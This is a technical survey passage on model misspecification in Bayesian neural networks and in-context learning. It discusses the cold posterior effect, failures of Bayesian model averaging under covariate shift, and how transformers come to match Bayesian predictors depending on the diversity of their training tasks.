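A Bayesian neural network can be wrong in its function class, its noise model, or its prior. The function class is the set of functions the network can compute with different weights. The noise model describes how the recorded labels depend on the function's output, for example how large the random errors are and whether they are independent. The prior determines how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive.

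Suppose the data follow the curve y = x² plus errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A learner limited to straight lines has the wrong function class. One that allows parabolas but assumes a standard deviation of 1 has the wrong noise model. One that gets both right but puts nearly all its prior probability on coefficients close to zero has a bad prior.

A hypothesis must assign probabilities to data, so it consists of a function and a noise model. An error in either can put the true source outside the hypothesis class. A bad prior leaves the source realizable, but gives it so little weight that even an exact posterior can forecast badly.

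### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared posteriors at different temperatures T:

P_T(w | D) ∝ [P(D | w) P(w)]^(1/T)

T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates more on the most probable weights. At T = 1/10, each example counts ten times. After 8 heads in 10 flips, for instance, Laplace's rule gives a 0.75 chance of heads, and its cold version at T = 1/10 gives 0.794. As T approaches zero, only the most probable setting of the weights remains. Ordinary training with weight decay approximates this maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution.

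Their main experiment used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They sampled weights with a version of SGD that adds noise at every step, and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At T = 1, the average classified 88.2 per cent of the test images correctly, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.2 per cent. Lowering T below 1/10 clearly improved both accuracy and log loss, and the average still beat the SGD network at T = 10⁻⁴. On film reviews, a different network reached 82.0 per cent accuracy at T = 1 and did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

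Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers on Bayesian deep learning had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published example that worked well at T = 1.

The direction of the effect is surprising if one expects misspecification to look as it did for Grünwald and van Ommen, who corrected for it by making the posterior wider, not narrower. Wilson and Izmailov expect neural networks to be misspecified, so they don't find the result discouraging, and they regard tempering as a way to express that expectation. But their view doesn't explain why the posterior would be too wide.

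### Inaccurate sampling

The cold posterior effect is weak evidence about the model if the sampled networks don't come from the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues tested their sampler on small networks, using artificial labels generated by a network drawn from the prior. T = 1 gave the best predictions in this test, as the theory requires. They also estimated that even with unlimited samples, T = 1 would perform worse than the cold posteriors.

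A more exact method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. It gives the particle random pushes and rejects some of the moves, so in the long run the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on ResNet-20, computing every step from the whole training set. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and the whole CIFAR-10 run, on 512 specialized chips, took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Separate runs differed in some of the weights but gave similar predictions for most images.

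At T = 1, the HMC average classified 89.6 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 83.4 per cent for a single SGD network and 88.5 per cent for an ensemble of 50 such networks. (The SGD figure is lower than in the earlier experiment mainly because Izmailov and colleagues didn't use altered copies of the training images.) On film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log loss than every other temperature they tried. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on the reviews with its default settings, and it reached 85.5 per cent at T = 1, against about 81 per cent in the original paper's main result. So the cold posterior effect on film reviews may have come largely from the sampler and its settings, in which case it isn't evidence against any part of the model.

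Approximations that take less compute can also produce the effect. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies a common method that approximates the posterior by treating all weights as independent. In the paper's examples, the method makes predictions too uncertain, and a suitable cold temperature recovers the exact posterior predictive.

### Data augmentation

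Most image classifiers are trained with data augmentation, meaning they learn from altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images and shifted crops. Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with and without augmentation, again using Wenzel and colleagues' code, and also varied the normalization, which rescales signals inside the network. The accuracies below are in per cent.

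| Normalization | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Filter response normalization | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Batch normalization | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Filter response normalization | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling the posterior raised accuracy by about four points with data augmentation and lowered it without augmentation. If augmentation is why cooling helps, the noise model is misspecified. The likelihood counts each photograph once, but the altered copies provide extra information, so the posterior is wider than it should be.

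It is less clear how much extra weight the copies deserve. Wenzel and colleagues' own analysis suggests that one shouldn't adjust the dataset size for augmentation at all. They also tried a network with neither augmentation nor batch normalization, and its accuracy was 87.8 per cent at T ≈ 0.02 and 87.1 per cent at T = 1, with almost the same log loss, so little of the original effect remained. However, Zhang's doctoral thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), cites work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even with a proper likelihood for augmented data. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also cites an argument that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation doesn't explain it in every model.

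### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, blames the noise model for a different reason. The makers of image datasets leave out ambiguous pictures. The people who labelled CIFAR-10 had instructions to exclude doubtful images, and its creator then checked every label. Suppose that S people label each image independently and that it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that an image enters with label y is then

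P(y | x, w)^S

A standard likelihood uses the first power of the label's probability, as if one person had labelled the image. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, a single label favours the first network by 1.8 to 1, but five agreeing labels favour it by 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1. Using the first power when five people agreed therefore undercounts the evidence, whereas the faulty instrument that recorded every coin flip four times overcounted it, so the correction here is a power above one.

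Aitchison tested the idea on galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies but by only about 20 per cent on the random ones. Both experiments used rotated copies of the images, so augmentation alone can't explain the difference. In another test, adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels first removed the benefit of cooling and then reversed it.

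A further experiment used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labeled by about 50 people. Cooling helped a lot when the network learned from one label per image, and far less when it learned from all 50. Aitchison acknowledges that this difference is partly a result of the setup, since 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, but responds that a Bayesian is supposed to use all the data.

The main difficulty for this explanation is the run without augmentation, in which cooling made predictions worse even though CIFAR-10 is curated. Curation may well strengthen the effect, but it doesn't seem to be enough to produce it in every set-up. Aitchison expects several causes, including inaccurate sampling, and warns that a need for very strong cooling may indicate other problems.

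Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, start from the same observation about clean labels but blame the prior, which they think overstates the randomness in the labels. They show that for Gaussian process regression, the posterior at any positive temperature is the exact posterior under some modified prior. Classification has no such direct equivalence, though they argue that cooling may still come closer to what people believe about the labels. The HMC samples fit this account less well. For some test images, some sampled networks were nearly certain of the right class and others were nearly certain of a wrong one, which doesn't look like the effect of a prior that overstates label noise.

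### Priors over weights

Bayesian neural networks usually have a normal prior for each weight, mainly because it is convenient. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from such a prior and found that a typical one put most of its probability on the same few classes for every photograph. The prior therefore doesn't match what anyone believes about a classifier before seeing data. But rescaling the prior by changing its variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect.

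Izmailov and colleagues' HMC runs suggest that the exact choice of prior matters fairly little. In classifying film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent, and the Bayesian model average beat SGD for every prior variance they tried. They conclude that the architecture influences which functions are probable more than the prior over weights does.

Recent work also points to priors as a problem in other settings. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Across 50 runs at each of five temperatures, scores on a set of simple video games were higher with colder posteriors. Reinforcement learning starts with little data, so a bad prior may do more harm there than in image classification. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* proposes priors that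 favour sparse networks, and argues that overparameterization makes it hard to see what a normal prior on weights implies about data.

### Underfitting

Zhang shows that the cold posterior effect requires underfitting as well as misspecification. Zhang raises only the likelihood to the power λ = 1/T, where T is the temperature. As λ increases, the average training loss of networks drawn from the posterior falls at a rate equal to the variance of ln P(D | w) among them. Cooling therefore always improves the fit to the training data. If it also improves predictions on new data, the standard posterior (T = 1) underfits, which Zhang defines as another posterior doing better on both training and new data. A misspecified model can also overfit, and then a warm posterior (T > 1) does better. Zhang demonstrates both cases in linear regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, so the effect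 requires neither a neural network nor inaccurate sampling.

Zhang also rewrites the tempered posterior as an ordinary one with a different noise model and prior. The new noise model is

q(y | x, w) = P(y | x, w)^λ / Σ P(y′ | x, w)^λ

with the sum over all labels y′. The new prior multiplies the old one by that same sum for each training input. With two classes and λ = 2, a network that gives one label a probability of 0.8 now gives it 0.94. The factor in the prior is 0.68 for such an image, 1 for an image on which the network is certain, and 0.5 for one on which it is undecided. Over 100 images, this favours a network that is always certain over one that is always undecided by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, before any labels arrive. The equivalence covers the posterior but not quite the forecasts, since the usual cold posterior still averages the original probabilities and not the sharpened ones.

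The rewriting also shows that cooling can help even when the model class isn't missing a function. A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, and the scores are exponentiated and normalized to give probabilities. Raising these probabilities to the power λ and normalizing again is the same as multiplying all the scores by λ, which the network can do by making its last-layer weights λ times as large. So the class already contained the sharpened distributions, but the posterior gave them too little probability.

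An overparameterized network can fit its training set exactly, so if its posterior underfits, the cause must be how the posterior distributes probability over the available functions. That depends on the prior and the noise model. The true function could still be missing from the function class, but its absence wouldn't explain the underfitting.

A shortage of functions should also matter less in larger networks, but the evidence on size is inconsistent. Wenzel and colleagues found that making a fully connected network deeper or wider strengthened the cold posterior effect, while Zhang concludes that larger models underfit less and show a weaker effect. Wenzel and colleagues' result may reflect a prior whose influence grows with the number of weights.

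No single explanation accounts for all these results. Data augmentation is the best-supported explanation for the original CIFAR-10 experiment, because removing it removes most or all of the cold posterior's gain. Other experiments support curated labels, poor priors and inaccurate sampling. These results aren't good evidence about whether the function class is large enough, because the cold posterior, the ordinary posterior and SGD all choose from the same functions.

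### Bayesian averages on corrupted images

The HMC average did well on ordinary test images, but it lost its advantage when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the images with noise, blur, fog and other disturbances. Averaged over all corruptions, HMC classified 70.9 per cent of images correctly, compared with 71.0 for a single SGD network and 77.0 for the ensemble. A cruder posterior sampler based on noisy SGD reached 78.8. HMC, the most exact Bayesian method, was therefore the least accurate of the methods they compared, even though a correct model would have given the best forecasts on average for these images too.

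In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why a Bayesian average can be less accurate than a MAP network when the test images are corrupted. In their most striking example, the Bayesian average classified 44 per cent of heavily pixelated photographs correctly and the MAP network 69 per cent, although the average was more than five points ahead on clean images.

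Their explanation starts from a pixel that is always zero in training, such as a corner pixel in the MNIST digits. A unit in the first layer receives the sum of each pixel's value times its weight, plus a constant. If pixel k is always zero, its weight w_k never affects a forecast on the training data, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. As long as the prior treats w_k as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into

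P(w | D) = P(w_k) P(other weights | D)

Each network sampled from the posterior thus has a weight for that pixel drawn at random from the prior. The weight has no effect while the pixel is zero. But suppose 100 such pixels each take the value 0.5 in a corrupted image, and the prior variance of each weight is 1/5. Together they add a random disturbance to the unit's input, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.2), or about 2.2. Averaging the forecasts of many networks doesn't cancel these disturbances, as it would in a model that is linear in its weights, because the units are nonlinear. A rectified linear unit, for instance, passes on only the positive disturbances.

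The MAP network doesn't have this problem. Only the prior affects its value of w_k, and a normal prior is highest at zero, so the weight is zero and the pixel has no effect on the output. In practice, this depends on weight decay, because without it the weight would stay at its random starting value, like the undetermined parameter c in the earlier curve-fitting example.

The same thing happens with any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training set. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The Bayesian average performed much worse with this noise, but the MAP network was hardly affected. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. The explanation also fits which types of corruption did the most harm. Random noise breaks the constant relations between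 pixels, while rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves them, and the Bayesian average performed much better on rotated or shifted digits than on noisy ones.

### Why the corner pixel is a problem of the prior

The MAP network has the same architecture as the Bayesian one, so its function is in the Bayesian network's function class. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the class contains a reasonable solution and that the failure occurs because the posterior doesn't narrow in some directions. More training images with black corners wouldn't help, because they give no information about the corner weights.

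They then changed only the prior, giving the first-layer weights a normal prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In directions in which the training images never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to zero. This prior made the Bayesian average considerably more accurate on many corrupted images and often competitive with an ensemble, but the average still did worse than the MAP network on images with altered contrast.

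Cooling the ordinary posterior to T = 0.01 was less effective. It reduces the variance of the corner weights by a factor of 100, and it helped with some types of noise. But it also changes the rest of the posterior, and accuracy fell on some other corruptions and did not improve significantly on average.

None of this proves that the true function is in the class. The MAP network misclassified 31 per cent of the heavily pixelated photographs, so its success shows only that the class contains something much better than the Bayesian average. But the corner-pixel failure would occur even if the class contained the true function. Suppose that the true classifier ignores all 100 corner pixels. Under the normal prior, the probability that all 100 weights into a given unit lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero is about 10⁻¹¹⁰. This probability is above zero, but training images with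 black corners can't increase it. If real sources were draws from this prior, corner pixels would often matter, and the Bayesian network's predictions would correctly allow for that. But the shape of a handwritten digit doesn't depend on the corner pixels, and the normal prior doesn't include that knowledge.

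## In-context learning as Bayesian inference within the training family

It is hard to choose a prior over a network's weights that matches what people know about the data. The prior over tasks in in-context learning is much easier to control, because an experimenter can choose the training tasks and their frequencies. The argument that made the posterior predictive the best forecast for a correctly specified Bayesian neural network also shows that the best possible network for such training forecasts exactly as a Bayesian with that prior over tasks would.

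### Why log loss leads to Bayesian forecasts

Suppose that a freshly drawn task generates each training sequence, and that task h comes up with probability P(h). The network never sees h. Among all the training sequences that begin with x, the share that continue with y is the posterior predictive Q(y | x). If the network forecasts M(y | x), its expected log loss after x is

−Σ Q(y | x) log₂ M(y | x) = −Σ Q(y | x) log₂ Q(y | x) + D(Q ‖ M)

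where the sums run over y. The first term on the right is the loss of the posterior predictive itself, which the network can't change. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore has a KL term of zero, and gives the Bayesian forecast, after every x that can occur in training.

A network can match the Bayesian forecast without explicitly carrying out Bayes' rule. For the network trained on coins with a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads, about 26.0 per cent of training sequences begin with three heads and 20.6 per cent with four, so three heads are followed by a fourth in 79 per cent of cases. This frequency is the Bayesian forecast, and the network can learn it whether or not it calculates a posterior probability for either coin. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, call such data "Bayes-filtered" because the averaging over tasks has already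 happened in the data.

The proof doesn't guarantee that a real network reaches the minimum. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the proof and adds the condition that some setting of the weights must produce Q, which is realizability at the level of weights. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves the same result for whole sequences, but cautions that it is far from clear that networks meet this condition or that SGD finds the right weights. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) gives a partial answer for one family of tasks. It constructs transformers that approximate the posterior predictive of a Gaussian process by running gradient descent inside the forward pass. The error depends on the number of attention layers and on how finely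 the network divides the range of possible outputs.

A network with nearly perfect training loss can still make large errors on rare tasks, and the loss does not constrain its forecasts on prompts that have probability zero. Suppose every training coin has either two heads or two tails. The prompt "head, tail" never occurs, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and the network's forecast depends entirely on its architecture and training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for tasks that lie in low-dimensional subspaces, that diverse training can still lead to good forecasts in regions where the training distribution has zero density.

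### Inferring a concept from a prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain how language models learn from prompts. In the paper's theory, the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token from each. Every document has a "concept", which sets the probabilities of moving between states. One concept might be the short biography, which goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, a model that infers this concept will continue with "Polish".

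The prompt, however, has a very low probability under the training distribution, because a biography follows "German" with an occupation and not with another person's name. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept is in the training family, which they call "well-specification", and that the model fits the training distribution exactly. But the process that produced the prompt joins separate examples together, which none of the training concepts normally does. The prompt is therefore misspecified by the definition used here, even though its concept is in the training family.

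They prove that this kind of misspecification can be harmless. After n examples, the weight of another concept θ relative to the true concept θ* is

P(θ) / P(θ*) × exp[n rₙ(θ)]

where rₙ(θ) is the logarithm of the ratio between the prompt's probability under θ and under θ*, divided by n. If each example gives more information about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure, rₙ(θ) settles below zero for every wrong concept and the wrong concepts lose their weight exponentially fast. The model's most likely answer then becomes as accurate as possible. The theorem covers only which answer is most likely, so the probabilities that the model gives could still be off.

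Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on a small artificial dataset built this way, and both learned in context. Larger models were more accurate in context than smaller ones, even when their pretraining loss was the same. The theory can't explain this difference because it assumes a perfect fit and so treats all models alike.

### Comparisons with exact Bayesian predictors

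Müller and colleagues turned the log-loss proof into a practical method. They sample many artificial datasets from a chosen prior, hide some of the labels in each, and train a transformer, called a "prior-data fitted network", to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset. The trained network can take a new dataset as its prompt and make predictions in a single forward pass.

In tests on Gaussian processes with fixed hyperparameters, where the exact posterior predictive has a formula, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Its loss came closer to the optimum as it trained on more datasets. When the hyperparameters are uncertain, no exact formula exists. In that case the network had a lower loss than two standard approximations, so by the proof it was closer to the true posterior predictive. It was also more than 200 times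 faster than either.

A network can also learn a prior over more complicated sources. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which trained networks came close to the Bayesian optimum on sources that change abruptly mid-sequence, where the network must also infer when the changes happen.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, made the comparison for a wide range of function families, including sparse and dense linear functions, sums of waves and quadratic functions. They trained with squared error, for which the best prediction is the posterior mean. In one experiment, each task was a noiseless linear function of ten inputs. Its first coefficient was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine came from a normal distribution. The transformer's errors were almost identical to those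 of the exact Bayesian predictor at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also computed the coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions on new inputs, and these matched the Bayesian predictor's coefficients too. This is a stricter test than comparing errors, because two predictors can be equally accurate and still make different predictions.

In their experiments with waves, a network's in-context preference for simple functions came from the training family. A network trained on functions that could each use any of ten frequencies had no preference for low ones. Another was trained on functions whose highest frequency ranged from one to ten, so low frequencies appeared in most functions and high ones in few. Given a short prompt, this network favoured low frequencies. Training data with mostly high frequencies produced the opposite preference. This in-context preference is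 separate from the preference for simple functions at the level of weights, which networks have before seeing any data.

A network that matches a Bayesian estimator should also make the same mistakes. *Universal priors* (2026) tests this on a statistical estimation problem, using training priors that contain only two, five or ten distributions, chosen so that even the exact Bayesian estimator would do poorly on some of them. The difference between the transformer and the Bayesian estimator was still very small compared with the Bayesian estimator's regret. Good performance by both does not easily explain this agreement.

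These comparisons are informative because the networks could have failed them. Feder and Urbanke also test a network against the Bayesian predictor without assuming that the network matches it.

### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

A network's error in context can be large because the network is a poor approximation to the Bayesian or because the prompt doesn't contain enough information. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate these for squared error. Let f be the true value that the network has to predict, M its prediction and B the posterior mean. Then

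E[(f − M)²] = E[(M − B)²] + E[(f − B)²]

The cross term vanishes because B is the average of f given the prompt. The first term on the right is the Bayes gap, which better training or a better architecture can reduce. The last term is the posterior variance, which doesn't depend on the network and shrinks only as the prompt gets longer.

For example, suppose a network has to estimate a coin's chance of heads, and every chance is equally likely. After k flips, the average posterior variance is 1/[6(k + 2)], which is 1/30 after three flips and 1/600 after 98. A network that sees only the last three flips, and makes the best use of them, has a mean squared error of 1/30 in both cases. After three flips, all of this error is posterior variance, and the Bayes gap is zero. After 98 flips, 19/600 of it is Bayes gap, because the network ignores the first 95 flips.

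Wakayama and Suzuki also prove a bound on the Bayes gap. Their network averages m learned features over the examples in the prompt and computes its prediction from the averages and the new input. After training on N prompts of length p, its expected Bayes gap is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of order

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here d is the number of inputs plus one, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the posterior mean depends on the prompt. The first term comes from the limited number of features, so it acts as a misfit at the level of weights, and the others come from limited training data. With the best choice of m, the first two terms together shrink like (pN)^(−2α/(d + 2α)). When α = 1, halving them takes four times as much data with one input and about 90 times as much with ten.

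This bound doesn't cover ordinary transformers, whose attention gives different examples different weights. But in experiments with a GPT-2 architecture, a formula that combined N and p explained 91 per cent of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas with only one of them explained 3 per cent or less. The experiments mixed linear and nonlinear tasks, and after about three examples the transformer was nearly as accurate as a Bayesian who already knew the task type. The theory predicts that the error from not knowing the type shrinks exponentially with the length of the prompt, but one of its terms includes a factor of (1 − π)/π, where π is the prior probability of the true type. This factor is 99 when π = 0.01 and infinite when π = 0, so the theorem gives no guarantee if the prior rules out the true type.

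Another theorem shows that under covariate shift, with the tasks and the noise unchanged, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions of prompts. Wakayama and Suzuki's conclusion that the shift affects only the Bayes gap needs a qualification, because the posterior variance depends on the new inputs, though not on the training inputs. The total error can therefore change even for an exact Bayesian. Suppose y = wx plus noise with variance 1, and w has a standard normal prior. After one example, the posterior variance of the prediction is 0.5 if the example and the new input are both at x = 1, and 0.9 if both are at x = 3.

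Guarantees of this kind are averages over tasks. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, study transformers that estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment. They prove that the estimates are as precise as possible for nearly all populations drawn from a distribution close to the training prior. To guarantee the same for one fixed population, their theory requires the number of training datasets to grow exponentially with the complexity of the prior.

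### The task-diversity threshold

If the training tasks are a sample from a broader distribution, the training family could mean either the sample or the distribution. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied which prior a network learns in that case. Each of their tasks is a vector w of eight coefficients, and each example is an input x with the output w·x plus noise of variance 0.25. They drew M vectors from a standard normal distribution, then trained a transformer on prompts of 16 examples that used only those M tasks.

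One Bayesian reference has the finite list as its prior. It predicts with an average of the M vectors, in which vector i has a weight proportional to

exp[−(sum of its squared errors on the prompt) / (2 × 0.25)]

The other Bayesian predictor has the whole normal distribution as its prior. It makes the same predictions as ridge regression, which fits a linear function while pulling the coefficients towards zero. By the log-loss argument, adapted to squared error, the predictor with the finite list as its prior is the one that exactly minimizes the training loss.

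A new task from the normal distribution is realizable under the normal prior but misspecified under the finite list. By a rough calculation, if the list contains 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) tasks, the closest one to a typical new task has a misfit of about 2.4 bits per example. With a million tasks, the misfit is still about one bit. At either size, a few examples are enough to make the misspecification clear.

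With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian with the finite list and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ tasks it matched ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks. Its training loss was then slightly higher than the finite-list Bayesian's, although it had seen nearly 4,000 sequences from each task and so had many chances to learn the list.

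Raventós and colleagues found the threshold by training for longer on the same tasks. More training made the transformer less like ridge regression when there were up to about 2¹⁴ tasks, and more like it when there were 2¹⁵ or more. Doubling the number of inputs only about doubled the threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small network larger raised it. To test whether the network had learned a blurred version of the training tasks, they also compared it with a Bayesian whose prior puts a small normal distribution around each one. The transformer did better on new tasks than this Bayesian, even with the best possible amount of blurring.

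Part of the explanation seems to have little to do with transformers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) finds the same effect in models that don't learn their own features. As the number of sampled tasks grows, their covariance becomes more even across directions and their higher-order statistics approach those of a normal distribution. A learner that picks up only the simple statistics of the sampled tasks will then behave as if its prior were the normal distribution, because those statistics are nearly the same for both.

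### Which prior a network settles on

With an intermediate number of training tasks, a network's prior can change during training. Panwar and colleagues repeated the regression experiment and found that with 2⁷ to 2¹¹ training tasks, the transformer first matched ridge regression on new tasks and then gradually lost this ability, a pattern known as transient generalization. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces this pattern in a simplified model, where the loss on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many.

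Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They call the Bayesian with the finite list the memorizing predictor and the one with the broad prior the generalizing predictor. They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

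γ N^(1−a) × (its advantage in training loss) − (its extra complexity)

where γ and a are constants. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the length of the list. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity from the size of the compressed code and data for each predictor, and raise this size to a power, which is a third constant to fit.

At the start of training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Evidence from the training data accumulates and eventually outweighs this term. Adding tasks delays the change because the list of tasks takes more space and the two predictors differ less in loss. If a were 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving the loss advantage would delay the change by a factor of 16.

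Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task and on drawing coloured balls from urns. Once they had fitted its three constants in each setting, the formula closely predicted transformers' forecasts throughout training, including for combinations of the number of tasks and training time left out of the fit. For linear regression, it explained 97 per cent of the variation on average. Wider networks memorized more, which in the model corresponds to a smaller penalty for complexity. The formula covers only prompts from the training tasks, and it assumes that only two predictors matter.

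Researchers disagree about what happens when the number of tasks is large. Raventós and colleagues trained a small transformer for four times as long and still saw it approach ridge regression when the number of tasks was above the threshold. They concluded that the two sides of the threshold differ in kind. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, so the threshold may only mark the point above which the change to memorizing takes longer than anyone has trained. In their formula, the delay can become arbitrarily long as the two predictors converge, so it is hard to distinguish the two views by experiment.

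Later theory suggests that delay and limited capacity can both contribute. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), documents come from D topics, each with its own probabilities for K words. After N documents of T words, the specialized solution has an excess loss of about DK/(2NT), which is the usual rate of half the number of parameters divided by the amount of data. With many topics, a general in-context solution appears first and later gives way to the specialized one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies a threshold number of tasks above which memorizing is slower than generalizing, and a higher one above which the network probably can't store all the tasks. In that case, the network can't express the memorizing predictor, so that predictor would never take over.

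Whether this behaviour counts as Bayesian depends on the choice of prior. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks, while Wurgaft and colleagues call it Bayesian with respect to the broad distribution. For realizability, the label matters less than the fact that a network that falls slightly short of the lowest training loss can have a prior that contains new tasks, which the perfect minimizer's prior excludes.

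### Recovering a prior from a model's own continuations

Most of these studies infer a network's prior by comparing its predictions with those of Bayesian predictors whose priors are known. This can mislead, because different posteriors can produce the same prediction. Suppose one predictor is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks the coin is equally likely to have a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads. Both forecast heads with probability 0.5, and their forecasts differ only after they see a flip. If it lands heads, the first still forecasts 0.5 for the next flip, while the second forecasts 0.68.

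Agreement on every possible sequence would settle the question for coins, because the probabilities of all sequences together determine the prior. But experiments compare predictions on a limited set of prompts, and often compare only the means. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example from regression with two coefficients, in which two priors lead to posteriors with the same mean but different shapes. For a certain new input, one posterior predicts a single most likely region for the output and the other predicts two, although their mean predictions are the same.

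They propose to recover the posterior itself with a method called predictive Monte Carlo. The procedure for coins is as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it generate a long continuation, drawing each flip from its own forecast and adding it to the prompt.
2. Calculate the share of heads in the completed sequence.
3. Repeat this many times from the same prompt, and plot how the shares are distributed.

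For a model that follows Laplace's rule, the frequencies of heads in long continuations are distributed according to the posterior. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the rule gives the next flip a 6/34 chance of heads. Each generated head raises the chance of further heads and each generated tail lowers it, so different continuations settle at different frequencies. These frequencies have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the same as the exact posterior. An empty prompt yields the prior in the same way. In Aswadi and colleagues' experiment, a transformer trained on coins of every bias came close to both the exact prior and the exact posterior.

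They then applied the method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. With only a few training tasks, the recovered priors matched the finite lists of those tasks. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization also appeared in the recovered posteriors. For urns, comparing predictions at the same prompt length didn't reveal the threshold, so the method can detect a change that this comparison misses.

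The method is valid only if the model's continuations behave like data from a fixed task in the long run. For coins, this means the order of the flips must eventually stop mattering. An exact Bayesian meets this condition, but nobody has verified it for trained transformers. In linear regression with eight training tasks, the posterior recovered from a prompt whose task was not among the eight matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing Bayesian. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the network had a different posterior or the method failed. They also leave open whether the method would work on large language models.

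### The experimenter's choice of test tasks

In nearly all the successes in this literature, the experimenter writes a program that generates tasks, trains a network on its output, and then uses the same program to generate the test prompts. The true task is therefore in the training family before training starts. Xie and colleagues state this as an assumption, Wakayama and Suzuki build it into their set-up, and Yan and colleagues allow only a limited departure from the training prior. Even the new tasks that Raventós and colleagues test come from the same normal distribution as the training tasks.

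The experiments test realizability at the level of weights, because their design does not guarantee that a transformer can express the posterior predictive for linear functions or Gaussian processes, or that SGD will find it. The small gaps between the transformer and the Bayesian predictor are good evidence that both are approximately true for these families. At the level of context, however, the experimenters ensure realizability by drawing test tasks from the training family, so a close match with the Bayesian predictor is no evidence that tasks from outside that family would also be realizable.

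## In-context learning on prompts outside the training family

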